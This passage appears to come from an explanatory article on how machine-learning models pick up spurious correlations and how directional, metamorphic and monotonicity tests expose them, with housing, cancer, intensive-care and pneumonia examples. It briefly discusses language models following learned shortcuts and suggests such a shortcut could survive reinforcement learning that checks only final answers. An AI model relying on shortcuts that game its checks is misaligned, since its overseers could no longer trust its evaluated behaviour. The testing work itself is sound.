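| CodeNet (milliseconds) | 165 | 269 | 530 | – |

In all four datasets, the error on the least familiar combinations was at least twice the error on the most familiar ones. A held-out set with the same mix as the training data would consist mainly of familiar combinations, so its error would be closer to the figures on the left of the table.

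These figures don't measure only reliance on the attribute, because rare combinations often involve extreme targets, such as very old people, who may be harder to judge regardless of the attribute. The number of training cases also doesn't reliably predict where a model will fail. In another experiment with turned digits, this time with four background colours, some sparse regions stayed easy while others had large errors. The average error was 7.5 degrees for the most familiar combinations and 20.2 degrees for those with 20 to 100 cases, but only 13.5 degrees for those with none.

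Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors by giving rare combinations more weight in training. Their measure of rarity took into account nearby target values and attributes with similar patterns. Their best overall results reduced the average error modestly, from 7.39 to 7.22 years on UTKFace and from 269 to 243 milliseconds on CodeNet. Weighting cases by rarity without the information about nearby values and similar attributes raised the UTKFace error to 8.42 years.

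### From the data to the language model

In the restaurant-review experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deleting some reviews had linked praise to mentions of ambiance. Researchers fine-tuned language models on about 2,000 of the remaining reviews to score each from 0 to 4. A model that looked only for mentions of ambiance could perfectly separate praise from criticism on held-out reviews filtered the same way.

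The researchers instead tested the models on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern, such as complaints that mentioned ambiance. On average, 40.3% of the predictions followed the ambiance pattern. Mistaking criticism for praise, or praise for criticism, always counts as following the pattern in this test set, so the figure includes some ordinary mistakes. It also excludes runs in which the models had not picked up the pattern, which makes it higher than the average over all runs. Even so, the models had clearly not adopted the shortcut completely, although nothing in the training data discouraged it. They had already learned a great deal about language, which may have helped.

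The experiment mainly tested consistency training, which encourages a model to give similar answers across different prompts or attempts, mostly without new correct labels. The training reduced reliance on ambiance in 86 of 173 runs, about what chance would give. A model can be consistent and still follow the wrong rule. Reliance fell in nine of ten exploratory runs with much larger models, and the average drop across all ten was about 25 percentage points, but ten runs are too few to establish that model size matters.

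Other kinds of training may do more to reduce reliance on spurious correlations. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' answers depended on their written reasoning or on irrelevant parts of the question. When they added a suggested wrong answer to addition problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 82.6%, while that of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, fell only from 99.6% to 97.8%. Across their experiments, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced this kind of spurious dependence, but training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did not. Such reinforcement learning still rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, so a shortcut that works on all the checked problems could presumably survive.

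A model therefore may or may not learn a given correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to test which correlations a model actually uses. In their main example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposed superficial patterns in the training examples, such as a negative word in the second sentence, and wrote each one as a short piece of code. Statistical tests on separate parts of the data narrowed these to ten that reliably went with a particular answer.

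UNMASK then checked whether the trained model gave that answer unusually often when the pattern was present but the answer was wrong. Where it did, a language model rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. UNMASK counted the pattern as one the trained model used if the trained model's confidence in the associated answer fell significantly and by more than a set minimum.

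BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same examples, used six. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of the associated answer were about ten times as high when the pattern was present (an odds ratio of 10.01). A developer who looked only at the strength of the correlation would have ranked this pattern among the likely problems.

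On the toxic-comment task, however, RoBERTa's accuracy in the worst group was 55.7%, about three points below BERT's.

In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct answer, but a rewrite can also change other things about a sentence. When several patterns occurred together, UNMASK removed them together, so its estimate for each one is an upper limit on that pattern's own effect. It can test only patterns that someone could write as a short program, which leaves out differences in topic or style.

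## How directional tests expose the relation

A directional test changes a single feature of a real home and compares the model's predictions before and after the change. The spurious relation shows up as a prediction that moves the wrong way, even though the same relation can raise the model's held-out score, which compares predictions with recorded prices.

### The procedure

To test how the housing model treats floor area, the developer would:

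1. Choose a feature and write down the expected direction. Here, removing floor area should not raise the price.
2. Draw a sample of real homes and save the model's prediction for each.
3. Change the feature by a set step, such as 10 m² less, and leave each home's other recorded features alone.
4. Run the model on the altered homes.
5. Count a violation wherever the new prediction has moved the wrong way by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.
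6. Divide the violations by the number of homes to get the failure rate.

If f is the model, a the floor area, x the home's other features, h the step and t the tolerance, a home fails when

f(a − h, x) − f(a, x) > t

This condition does not include the recorded price, so the developer needs no new labels and can run the test on homes that have never been sold.

Jordan compares the new prediction with the recorded price, which can miss violations. In the running example, a 75 m² city home is worth 600 thousand, and the straight-line model prices it at 510 thousand. Removing 10 m² raises the prediction to 533 thousand, which is a violation, but Jordan's comparison would miss it because 533 thousand is still below 600 thousand. Across the whole market, removing 10 m² raises the prediction for every home, but a comparison with recorded prices would flag only about 63% of them.

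The comparison can also raise false alarms when a model already overprices a home. The rule 250 + 2 × area prices a 140 m² suburban home at 530 thousand. Removing 10 m² lowers this to 510 thousand, as it should, but the home would fail the test because 510 thousand is still above its recorded price of 330 thousand.

The tolerance has to be chosen with the size of the step in mind. The straight-line model adds 2.38 thousand to the predicted price for every square metre removed. With a tolerance of 5 thousand, every home passes when the step is 2 m², because the price rises by only 4.76 thousand. A step of 3 m² raises it by 7.14 thousand, so every home fails.

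### From metamorphic testing to CheckList

Software testers used the same idea long before anyone applied it to house prices. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) deals with programs whose output is hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. A tester can run the program both ways, and if the distances differ, the program has a fault.

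The tester doesn't need to know the correct distance, only how two outputs should be related. Matching distances don't prove that the program works, because both could be wrong by the same amount.

Ribeiro and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in 2020 with CheckList, a testing method and software tool. Besides directional expectation tests, it has two other types:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. A model that rates sentiment should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
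- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as a place name, and expects the output to stay the same.

"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" tested sentiment systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. The directional tests added a sentence such as "You are lame" or "You are extraordinary" to tweets addressed to airlines. A system failed on a tweet if a negative sentence raised the sentiment score, or a positive one lowered it, by more than 0.1.

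| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative phrase added, score rose | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Positive phrase added, score fell | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Place name changed, prediction changed | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |

These figures are old and don't measure current products, but they show why it is worth testing a change in both directions. Microsoft's system handled almost every negative phrase correctly but failed on about one in eight positive ones, so a tester who had tried only negative phrases would have thought it nearly faultless.

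### How the step size changes the result

In the running example, the straight-line model fails for every home at any step if the tolerance is zero. The flexible model is harder to catch because its predicted price falls with size only between about 88 and 112 m². If p(a) is the probability that a home of area a is in the city, removing h square metres raises the flexible model's prediction when

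400 × [p(a − h) − p(a)] > 2 × h

The left side is the amount the model adds because the smaller home looks more like a city home, and the right side is the amount it subtracts for the lost space. When h is 40, the right side is 80, so a home fails the test if its estimated chance of a city address rises by more than 0.2. For a 140 m² suburban home, the chance rises from almost 0 to 0.5, and the predicted price rises from 330 to 450 thousand.

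Solving the condition for each step gives the sizes of home that fail, and the bell curves give the share of homes with those sizes:

| Floor area removed | Straight-line model, homes failing | Flexible model, sizes that fail | Flexible model, homes failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 100% | 88 to 112 m² | 3% |
| 10 m² | 100% | 92 to 118 m² | 4.5% |
| 20 m² | 100% | 94 to 126 m² | 9.5% |
| 40 m² | 100% | 96 to 144 m² | 30% |

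With a step of 40 m², about 60% of suburban homes and fewer than 1% of city homes fail, which averages to 30%. A larger step finds more failures because a home that starts outside the range where predicted price falls with size can still fail if the step carries it far enough across that range.

Larger steps can also miss failures. Removing 1 m² from a 90 m² city home raises the prediction from 619 to 620 thousand, a violation. Removing 40 m² takes the home past the peak of the curve and lowers the prediction to 550 thousand, so the test passes. A developer would do better to try several step sizes than to look for the best one.

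Adding 40 m² instead of removing it also gives a failure rate of 30%, but the failures are now in the city. The predicted price of a 60 m² city home drops from 570 to 450 thousand when its size is increased to 100 m². A developer who tested only reductions in size might conclude that the model was safe for city owners.

The number of homes tested matters too. Jordan's imaginary developer tested one random row. With a very small step, a one-row test would miss the flexible model's fault 97% of the time, a 20-row test about 54%, and a 100-row test about 5%. With a step of 40 m², a 10-row test would miss it only about 3% of the time.

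Very small steps work especially poorly for models built from decision trees, which change their predictions only when a feature crosses a threshold. Most small steps cross no threshold, so the prediction stays the same and the home passes the test.

If the developer tests every smaller size for each home instead of using fixed steps, the flexible model fails the test for just over half of all homes, including nearly every suburban one. It predicts a price of 620 thousand at 88 m², and a suburban home would need about 285 m² to be priced higher than that.

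### Searching for violations

Trying every value is easy with one feature but soon becomes impossible with many. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, developed a way to search for violations instead of waiting for a sample to hit one. A model is monotone in a feature if its output never falls as the feature rises. They distinguish two versions:

- Under weak monotonicity, the output must not fall when the feature rises and all the other features stay the same.
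- Under strong monotonicity, it must not fall when the feature rises, whatever happens to the other features.

A directional test checks the weak version. The strong version would be wrong for a housing model that takes location as an input, because it would require the model to price a 140 m² suburban home at least as high as a 60 m² city home. The actual prices are 330 thousand for the suburban home and 570 thousand for the city home.

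A small example is a decision tree that decides how large a loan to offer. It offers a high loan to someone with an income of 30 thousand dollars and a contract length of 9, but only a medium loan if the contract length is 10 and nothing else changes. This violates the rule that a longer contract should not reduce the loan. The five applicants in the training data are all consistent with that rule, and the violation comes from how the tree assigns loans to cases between them.

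To find such pairs in a model whose workings are hidden, Sharma and Wehrheim first run it on many inputs, mostly random, and train a decision tree to imitate it. They translate the tree into logical formulas and use a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for two inputs on which the tree violates monotonicity. They then run the original model on that pair. If the model does not violate monotonicity there, they test variations on the pair. If those reveal no violation either, they retrain the tree with the new predictions and search again.

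The search found violations in 68 of 90 models, which came from nine learning algorithms and ten datasets. Random testing that spread its cases widely found violations in 58, and a general-purpose random testing tool found them in 42. On a dataset of median home values in 506 census tracts, the search found violations in the models from all eight ordinary algorithms. The ninth, LightGBM, had rules meant to prevent violations, but the search still found some in two of its ten models. Both random methods missed these violations.

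In nine models, the search missed a violation that at least one random method found. When the solver finds no violation, it has shown only that the imitation tree is monotone, and the model itself may not be.

A model needed only one violating pair to be counted among the 68, so the total is weak evidence of how many real cases these models get wrong. Both housing models would count equally, although a 10 m² step produces a violation on every home with one model and on fewer than one in twenty with the other. Searching for violations is the better choice when even a rare one would matter, as in a rule for granting loans. The developer still has to sample real homes to find out how often real owners would get bad advice.

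*Talking Trees* (2025) measures violations case by case, by looking at how each case's prediction varies with the feature. If A cases have at least one violation and B cases have none, the index is

(B − A) ÷ (B + A)

The index runs from −1, when every case has a violation, to 1, when none has. Both housing models would score −1 if the developer varied each home's size across the full range and tracked the prediction. Floor area is each model's only feature, so all homes share the same curve, and a fall anywhere in it is a violation for every home. The index is more informative for models with many features. In *Talking Trees*, the language model GPT-5 built decision trees after receiving a list of expected directions. Its trees scored close to 1 on every dataset, higher than trees from a standard algorithm without the list.

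### A cancer model that failed

*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) shows what a directional test can find in a model that looks sound. The study used records of 435 bladder cancer patients from a British trial, 153 of whom had a recurrence. The researchers trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict recurrence from 18 features. Clinical guidelines gave an expected direction for seven of these features.

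For each patient, the researchers changed one of the seven features to the next worse value in the data and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They repeated this over 50 splits of the data.

| Feature made worse | Tests in which predicted risk fell | Largest fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ (a flat, high-grade tumour) | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
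| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Earlier recurrence rate | 7.6% | 10.8 |

The test counted every decrease, whatever its size, so the percentages include some too small to affect anyone's treatment. But the largest decreases could well change how closely a doctor monitors a patient.

The researchers also tested logistic regression, in which, as in the straight-line housing model, each feature either raises or lowers the prediction for everyone. It failed every test for carcinoma in situ. Its failure rate averaged 41.1% over the seven features, compared with 47.5% for XGBoost. The simpler model was not much safer, but its errors would have been easier to spot because each would appear as a negative coefficient.

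The usual accuracy score, AUC, did not reveal the errors. XGBoost scored 0.718, and a version that could not make these errors scored 0.723, a difference small enough to be chance. Abbas and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the features. A chart of the most important features did not reveal the problem either, because stage and carcinoma in situ were not in the top ten. Someone who checked the signs of the contributions for those two features could still have found the reversal, because the higher a patient's stage, the more it tended to lower the predicted risk.

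Looking at the raw data would not have been enough to predict the model's errors. Patients at higher stages had fewer recurrences in this trial, so a careful analyst might have expected the model to get the effect of stage wrong. But patients with more tumours had more recurrences, as guidelines predict, and the model still got the direction of that relation wrong in 19.7% of tests.

### Directional tests on language models

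Language models can make the same kinds of prediction from written notes. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) gave eight of them notes on 1,001 intensive-care patients and asked for each patient's risk of dying in hospital. It then changed one item at a time, such as raising a heart rate from 89 to 120, which produced 166,731 altered cases. The predicted risk should rise when a vital sign becomes more abnormal and fall when it becomes more normal.

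On the original notes, the risk moved in the expected direction in 67.1% of tests on average. On short templates that listed only the vital signs and basic facts such as age, the figure was 87.9%. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in a full note weakens the effect of the vital signs. A developer who ran the tests only on templates would therefore have overestimated how well the models handle real notes.

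A model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether its predictions moved in the right direction. On the original notes, Phi4-14B had the highest share of correct directions, 73.1%, and the lowest accuracy, 28%. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 88%, but got the direction right in only 64.6% of tests. Only 7% of the patients died, so a model that always predicted survival would have been more accurate than either, at 93%. The directional test counts even a tiny movement in the right direction as a success, and Phi4-14B's predictions barely moved, with fewer than 1% of the changes altering its answer.

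Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three older models, including GPT-4. On average, 18% failed. Most of the tests expected the answer to stay the same or to become different, but three expected a sentiment rating to become stronger:

| Change to the text | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Full stops become exclamation marks | 13% |
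| Emphasising adverbs added | 14% |
| Nouns and adjectives put in capitals | 21% |

Altering text is less exact than subtracting 10 from a floor area. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 failures of all kinds by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. The most common problem was that the alteration had changed the text too much or too little. One test changed "capital" to "apitpul", which made a different answer understandable. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind these tests, reports that 0% to 70% of the failures checked were false alarms, depending on the test and the task.

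Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test nine more times, and only 28% failed all ten runs, although 62% failed more than half. A tester who runs each comparison once can therefore mistake ordinary variation for a fault. A model can also pass a test with a wrong answer. In about 27% of all the tests, the model passed although its original answer was wrong.

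### Altered cases that could not exist

Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed can produce an unrealistic home. If a developer reduces a five-bedroom home from 140 m² to 40 m², the model has to price five bedrooms in 40 m². The training data contains no similar homes, so the predicted price reveals little about how the model would treat real ones.

The running example has impossible cases too. About 9% of city homes are smaller than 40 m², so removing 40 m² leaves a negative floor area. The flexible model passes the test on all of these homes, so excluding them raises its failure rate at this step from 30% to 32%.

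Some published tests have the same weakness. In *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems*, Yan tests a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. One test lowers a first-class passenger's fare from 71 to 5, which seems implausibly low. *DeVisE* draws values evenly from its lowest heart-rate range, 1 to 40 beats a minute, and acknowledges that this produces rare values.

Abbas and colleagues reduced the problem by using only values that occurred in their data. This rules out a heart rate of 3, but not an unrealistic combination of values, because a value that is common on its own may never occur with the patient's other features.

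Sometimes a directional test should change related features together. When Yan's test changes a passenger's sex from female to male, it also changes the title from Mrs to Mr. *Vital Trace* (2026), which predicts the course of patients' illnesses, does the same with laboratory results. To simulate recovery in a patient whose lactate is rising, the test caps the level and also changes the recorded trend from rising to stable. If it changed only the level, the trend would still indicate that the patient was getting worse.

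In housing, the expected price change depends on which features stay fixed. An extension usually adds both a bedroom and floor area, and the price should not fall. Adding a bedroom without floor area means dividing the same space into smaller rooms. Some buyers would pay less for that, so a model that lowers the price may be correct.

Discarding altered homes that are unlike those in the table would not remove every unrealistic case if the table has no location column. Removing 80 m² from a 140 m² suburban home gives a 60 m² suburban home, and the invented market has practically none of those. But in the table, this home looks like an ordinary 60 m² home. The model also prices it like one, which is why the test exposes the fault.

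### Choosing expectations

A directional test can find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. The developer in Jordan's example tested expectations about floor area and bathrooms. If the model had also learned a wrong effect for the age of a building, neither test would have shown it.

Prompting people to consider more possibilities seems to help. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that recognises duplicate questions. On average, those who worked unaided covered about three kinds of language ability and found 2.2 significant bugs, while those given a list of abilities to consider covered 7.5 and found 5.5 bugs. Each group had only six people, and they wrote only minimum functionality tests, but a similar checklist seems likely to help with directional tests.

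The direction a test expects can also be wrong. *DeVisE* treats a systolic blood pressure of 120 to 139 as more severe than one of 90 to 119, so a language model was counted as wrong if it predicted a lower risk of death when the pressure rose from 95 to 125. A doctor might agree with that prediction, since low blood pressure is often the greater danger in intensive care.

Even with the right expectation, passing a directional test shows only that the prediction moves in the correct direction. When 2% of the homes in the training data are in the city, the straight-line model's slope is 0.21 instead of 2. The model passes for every home, but removing 40 m² lowers its prediction by only about 8 thousand, while the home's value falls by 80 thousand. A developer who knows roughly what a square metre is worth can set a stricter test, for example requiring the predicted price to fall by at least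 40 thousand when 40 m² is removed.

When a learned model fails a test, the developer has less information about the cause than when ordinary software does. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that an ordinary failure leads to a specific place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters and in training data that the tester has never seen. The housing model has only two parameters, a base price and a slope, but neither represents location.

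## How to find out why a directional test failed

A failed directional test shows that a prediction moved the wrong way, but not why. There are four possible explanations, and different evidence supports each:

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| An omitted variable | The slope changes sign within groups of similar cases, or shifts with the mix of the training data |
| Noise or too few cases | The slope varies from one sample to the next, or has the wrong sign only where cases are scarce |
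| A mistaken intuition | The slope keeps its sign within groups, in new samples and in different mixes, and there is a plausible reason for it |
| A test that held the wrong things fixed | The prediction moves as expected once related features change together |

To gather this evidence, a developer can plot the predictions case by case, then compare slopes within groups, then add the suspected variable and refit, and finally retrain on different data. Plotting needs only the trained model and its inputs, while the later steps usually need more data or more work.

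### Plotting each home's curve

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation plots, which extend a directional test from one step to a feature's whole range. To draw one for floor area, the developer takes a home, keeps its other features at their recorded values, runs the model at every floor area in the data and joins the predictions into a curve. The developer then repeats this for every other home. Averaging the curves gives a partial dependence plot, an older tool.

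Averaging the curves for individual cases can hide a failure. In one simulated dataset, the outcome rose by 5 for each unit of a feature in half the cases and fell by 5 in the other half. The average curve was almost flat, although the individual curves clearly rose or fell.

In the running example, floor area is the only feature, so every home has the same curve. Suppose the flexible model also uses the buyer's household income, which averages 100 thousand in the city and 60 thousand in the suburbs, as before. Each curve still has a stretch where the predicted price falls, but its position now depends on income. It is centred at about 94 m² for a household earning 60 thousand and about 106 m² for one earning 100 thousand. Individual curves fall by up to 34 thousand per square metre, but their average falls by at most 14 thousand per square metre because they drop at different floor areas.

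When income is high, a home has to be larger before the model stops pricing it like a city home. This shift suggests that the model is using size and income as signs of the same missing variable.

If some curves rise and others fall, the developer can look for a feature that separates them. Goldstein and colleagues trained a model to predict median home values in census tracts around Boston. The average curve for home age was nearly flat. When they coloured the individual curves by number of rooms, they found that predictions rose with age in tracts with larger homes and fell in tracts with smaller ones. Both directions could be correct, since buyers may like old houses only when they are spacious.

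Marking each case's recorded value on its curve also helps. In a model of white wine quality, the predicted score for many low-alcohol wines fell and then rose as pH increased, but none of these wines in the data had a pH in the range where the score rose. A prediction that moves the wrong way in such a range is weak evidence of an omitted variable, because the model is extrapolating.

### Comparing slopes within groups

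The next step is to divide the recorded sales into groups that might matter and fit a line of price against size in each. In the running example, the slope turns positive within each place, which is strong evidence that a difference between the two places causes the reversal.

The housing table has no location column, so the developer would first have to look up some addresses. A small sample could be enough. If haggling adds to prices a random variation with a standard deviation of 50 thousand, then with 50 homes from each place, the slope in either place would fall between about 1 and 3 in 95% of samples, far from −2.38.

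The result depends on how the homes are grouped. Splitting them by odd and even house numbers would leave the slope at −2.38 in both groups. Splitting them at a buyer income of 80 thousand would give −1.96 in both. About 84% of the homes in the high-income group are in the city and 84% of those in the low-income group are in the suburbs, so each group still contains both city and suburban homes. A small change like this suggests that the grouping is related to the missing variable but does not capture it.

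If the slope stays negative in every sensible grouping, it becomes more likely that the developer's intuition was wrong. An omitted variable could still be the cause, because the developer may not have thought of the right groups.

### Adding the suspected variable and refitting

If the groups point to location, the developer can add each home's location to the data and retrain the model. In the running example, this changes the slope from −2.38 to 2. Adding income instead changes it only to −1.90, as one would expect from an imperfect measure of location. If adding a variable hardly changes the slope, the variable is probably not the cause, or it is measured too poorly to help.

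Hu and Yang showed that searching through enough columns can produce a change of sign, so the change alone does not prove that location is the explanation. They propose using independent data to detect such searches. The evidence for location is much stronger if the developer had a reason to suspect it before refitting and the same change appears in a second set of sales.

Signs can also be unstable when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Hu and Yang describe an analysis of economic growth that compared 67 candidate variables in nearly 89 million regressions. Half of the 18 top-ranked variables changed sign in more than 2% of the sampled models.

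### Retraining on a new sample or a different mix

Retraining on a new sample with the same mix shows whether noise caused the failure. Suppose the developer has only ten suburban sales, with the same haggling as before. The true slope is 2, but about one in 20 such samples would give a negative one. With 30 sales, fewer than one in 500 would. The slope of −2.38 in the mixed market recurs in sample after sample, so noise doesn't explain it.

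Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used resampling to judge odd features of a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. The predicted risk jumped at about age 86 and dropped after 100. When they trained the model on 100 resampled versions of the data, the results varied so much at the highest ages that the risk could have been constant from 90 onwards, so they suspected that the drop was not real. The jump at 86 was harder to judge, because it might be an artefact or might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently. They suggested training on another sample to see whether the jump persisted.

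Resampling can make a result look more certain than it is if it ignores clusters in the data. Reinke, Li and colleagues found this kind of problem in tests on surgical videos (*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, 2025). Homes in one town share its price level, so a developer with sales from many towns should resample whole towns as well as individual homes.

Retraining the model on a different mix of data tests for an omitted variable. In the running example, the slope changes with the share of city homes because the model isn't given location. If no variable were omitted and buyers everywhere preferred smaller homes, the slope would be negative and the same in every mix.

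The slope may also shift because buyers in different places value space differently. The slopes within each place would then differ too, so the developer should look at both results together. A steady slope is less informative, because the developer may have varied the mix in a way unrelated to the missing variable.

### When the intuition is wrong

Most people would expect another bedroom to raise a home's price, but at a fixed floor area it means smaller rooms.

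*The Evaluation of Residential Living Space*, by Rasmussen and Zuehlke, uses 1982 data on 138 detached houses in Tallahassee, Florida. Their simplest model predicted the logarithm of the price from floor area, bedrooms and other features. In that model, another bedroom at the same floor area lowered the predicted price by about 6%, although this effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The model applied the same percentage effect to every house, whether its rooms were cramped or spacious.

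They then added the squares of floor area and bedrooms, and the product of the two. In this model, the effect of bedrooms, as a share of the price, is

0.54 − 0.36 × bedrooms + 0.33 × floor area

where floor area is in thousands of square feet. More space makes another bedroom more valuable, and more existing bedrooms make it less so. Rasmussen and Zuehlke evaluated the formula for a house with three bedrooms and 1,800 square feet (167 m²), which gives 0.054, or a rise of 5.4%.

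That figure is the slope at exactly three bedrooms, whereas a directional test adds a whole bedroom. The average effect between three and four bedrooms is the formula's value at 3.5, which is −0.126. Dividing the same 1,800 square feet into four bedrooms instead of three therefore lowers the price by about 12%. The same calculation gives the size above which another bedroom raises the price:

| Bedrooms, at the same floor area | Price rises if the house is larger than |
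|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 | 1,090 sq ft (101 m²) |
| From 3 to 4 | 2,180 sq ft (203 m²) |
| From 4 to 5 | 3,270 sq ft (304 m²) |

According to this equation, a model is correct to lower the price of the 1,800-square-foot house when the developer adds a fourth bedroom. The exact sizes are uncertain because they come from a small sample in one city. But the equation fits better than the simple model, and it passed a standard check for missing variables or a wrong functional form that the simple model failed.

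Individual curves for bedrooms would help to distinguish this explanation from an omitted variable. If small rooms are the reason, adding bedrooms should lower the predicted price of small houses more than that of large ones. A missing neighbourhood column would not obviously produce that pattern.

### When the test holds the wrong things fixed

If the developer was thinking of an extension, they reasonably expected a higher price, but a test that changes only the number of bedrooms does not check that expectation.

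Rasmussen and Zuehlke estimated how adding a fourth bedroom of 110 square feet would change a home's price. Their simple model predicted almost no change, and they reported a rise of 11% from the more flexible one. They got the 11% by adding up slopes at three bedrooms. Entering four bedrooms and 1,910 square feet into the flexible model's equation gives a fall of about 3.5%, while adding 200 square feet instead of 110 gives a rise of about 3.5%. The published coefficients are rounded, so either of these last two figures could be off by several percentage points. Even so, the size of the new room clearly matters, and a useful test would have to specify it.

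Distance to work is another example. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) used the same Boston housing data as Goldstein and colleagues. Home values tended to be higher in areas farther from the main employment centres. But when Zhao and Hastie varied only the distance in a trained model, it predicted higher values close to the centres. They suggest that people will pay to be near the centre, all else being equal, but that urban areas may have drawbacks such as more crime.

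Home prices can rise with distance overall even if they don't rise when distance alone changes. The total effect of distance includes the effects of everything that changes with it, such as crime, while the direct effect holds those things fixed. Someone who knew only that suburban homes cost more might expect the prediction to rise in a test that changes only distance, and wrongly conclude that the model had failed when it didn't.

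*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show a direct effect. It also defines a total dependence plot, in which changing one feature also changes the features that depend on it. Drawing one requires a model of how the features affect each other, which the price model alone does not provide.

### An accurate pattern that would have endangered patients

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. Caruana and colleagues report that one method learned a readable rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

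Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The omitted variable was the care, which affected survival and was related to asthma but was not among the model's inputs.

The pattern was accurate in the records, so a model that learned it would score better on held-out patients from the same hospitals. Using it to decide admissions was dangerous because the low death rate depended on intensive care, which the model might lead doctors to withhold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die when treated at home. The records show a risk of 5%, so the model recommends home treatment, and 200 of every 1,000 asthma patients die instead of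 50.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. Both kinds of model had learned that asthma lowered risk, but in the logistic regression the researchers could see the coefficient and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

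The worry seems to have been justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 of the patients to train a model that shows a separate curve for each feature. It learned the asthma pattern again and associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. They suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but say this needs further investigation.

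Some of the four steps would be difficult here. A researcher could compare patients who received the same level of care, but there may be few asthma patients who received only ordinary care. Creating a different mix of cases would mean withholding treatment from some asthma patients, which Caruana rejects as unethical. Medical knowledge was therefore essential to recognising the problem.

### If the mix never changes

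A developer could object that the housing model needs no repair. If location is unavailable and future sales have the same mix of homes as the training data, no other straight line predicts prices better.

This is a good argument for the lender, but not for the owner planning an extension. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) similarly considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

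Zhao and Hastie explain when a model's response can be read as the effect of changing a feature. They give three requirements: a model that predicts well, knowledge of how the variables affect each other, and a suitable plot. The formula for a partial dependence plot turns out to be the same as one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived for estimating causal effects. For floor area, it is

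E[price | do(area = a)] = average over all homes of E[price | area = a, other features]

The formula gives the causal effect if the other features meet Pearl's back-door criterion. None of them may be an effect of floor area, and together they must block every "back-door path", which usually means accounting for anything that influences both floor area and price. Location influences both, so a model without it does not meet the criterion.

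With location included, the formula can be worked out for the running example. At 120 m², a city home costs 690 thousand and a suburban one costs 290 thousand. Half the homes are in each place, so the average is 490 thousand:

| Floor area (m²) | Average price of homes that have this area (thousands) | Average price if every home had this area (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 610 | 410 |
| 100 | 450 | 450 |
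| 120 | 290 | 490 |

The middle column falls because the larger homes are mostly in the suburbs. The last column rises by 2 thousand per square metre, which is the figure the owner needs. That column depends partly on extrapolation, because there are hardly any 120 m² homes in the city or 80 m² homes in the suburbs.

*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) points out that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion. Zhao and Hastie are cautious about their results for this reason. In their models of Boston housing, predicted home values changed little with air pollution until it reached a certain level, then dropped. They say the drop could be a real effect or the result of something unmeasured, and that telling which would take further investigation.

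### How strong an unseen variable would have to be

If the developer cannot record location, they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unseen variable would have to be to reverse the slope. Under the omitted-variable formula for the straight-line model, a variable that accounts for all the variation in price that floor area leaves unexplained would also have to account for more than 68% of the variation in floor area. If it accounts for only half of the remaining variation in price, it would have to account for more than 81% of the variation in floor area. Location accounts for all of the remaining variation in price and 88% of the variation in floor area, so it is strong enough to reverse the slope.

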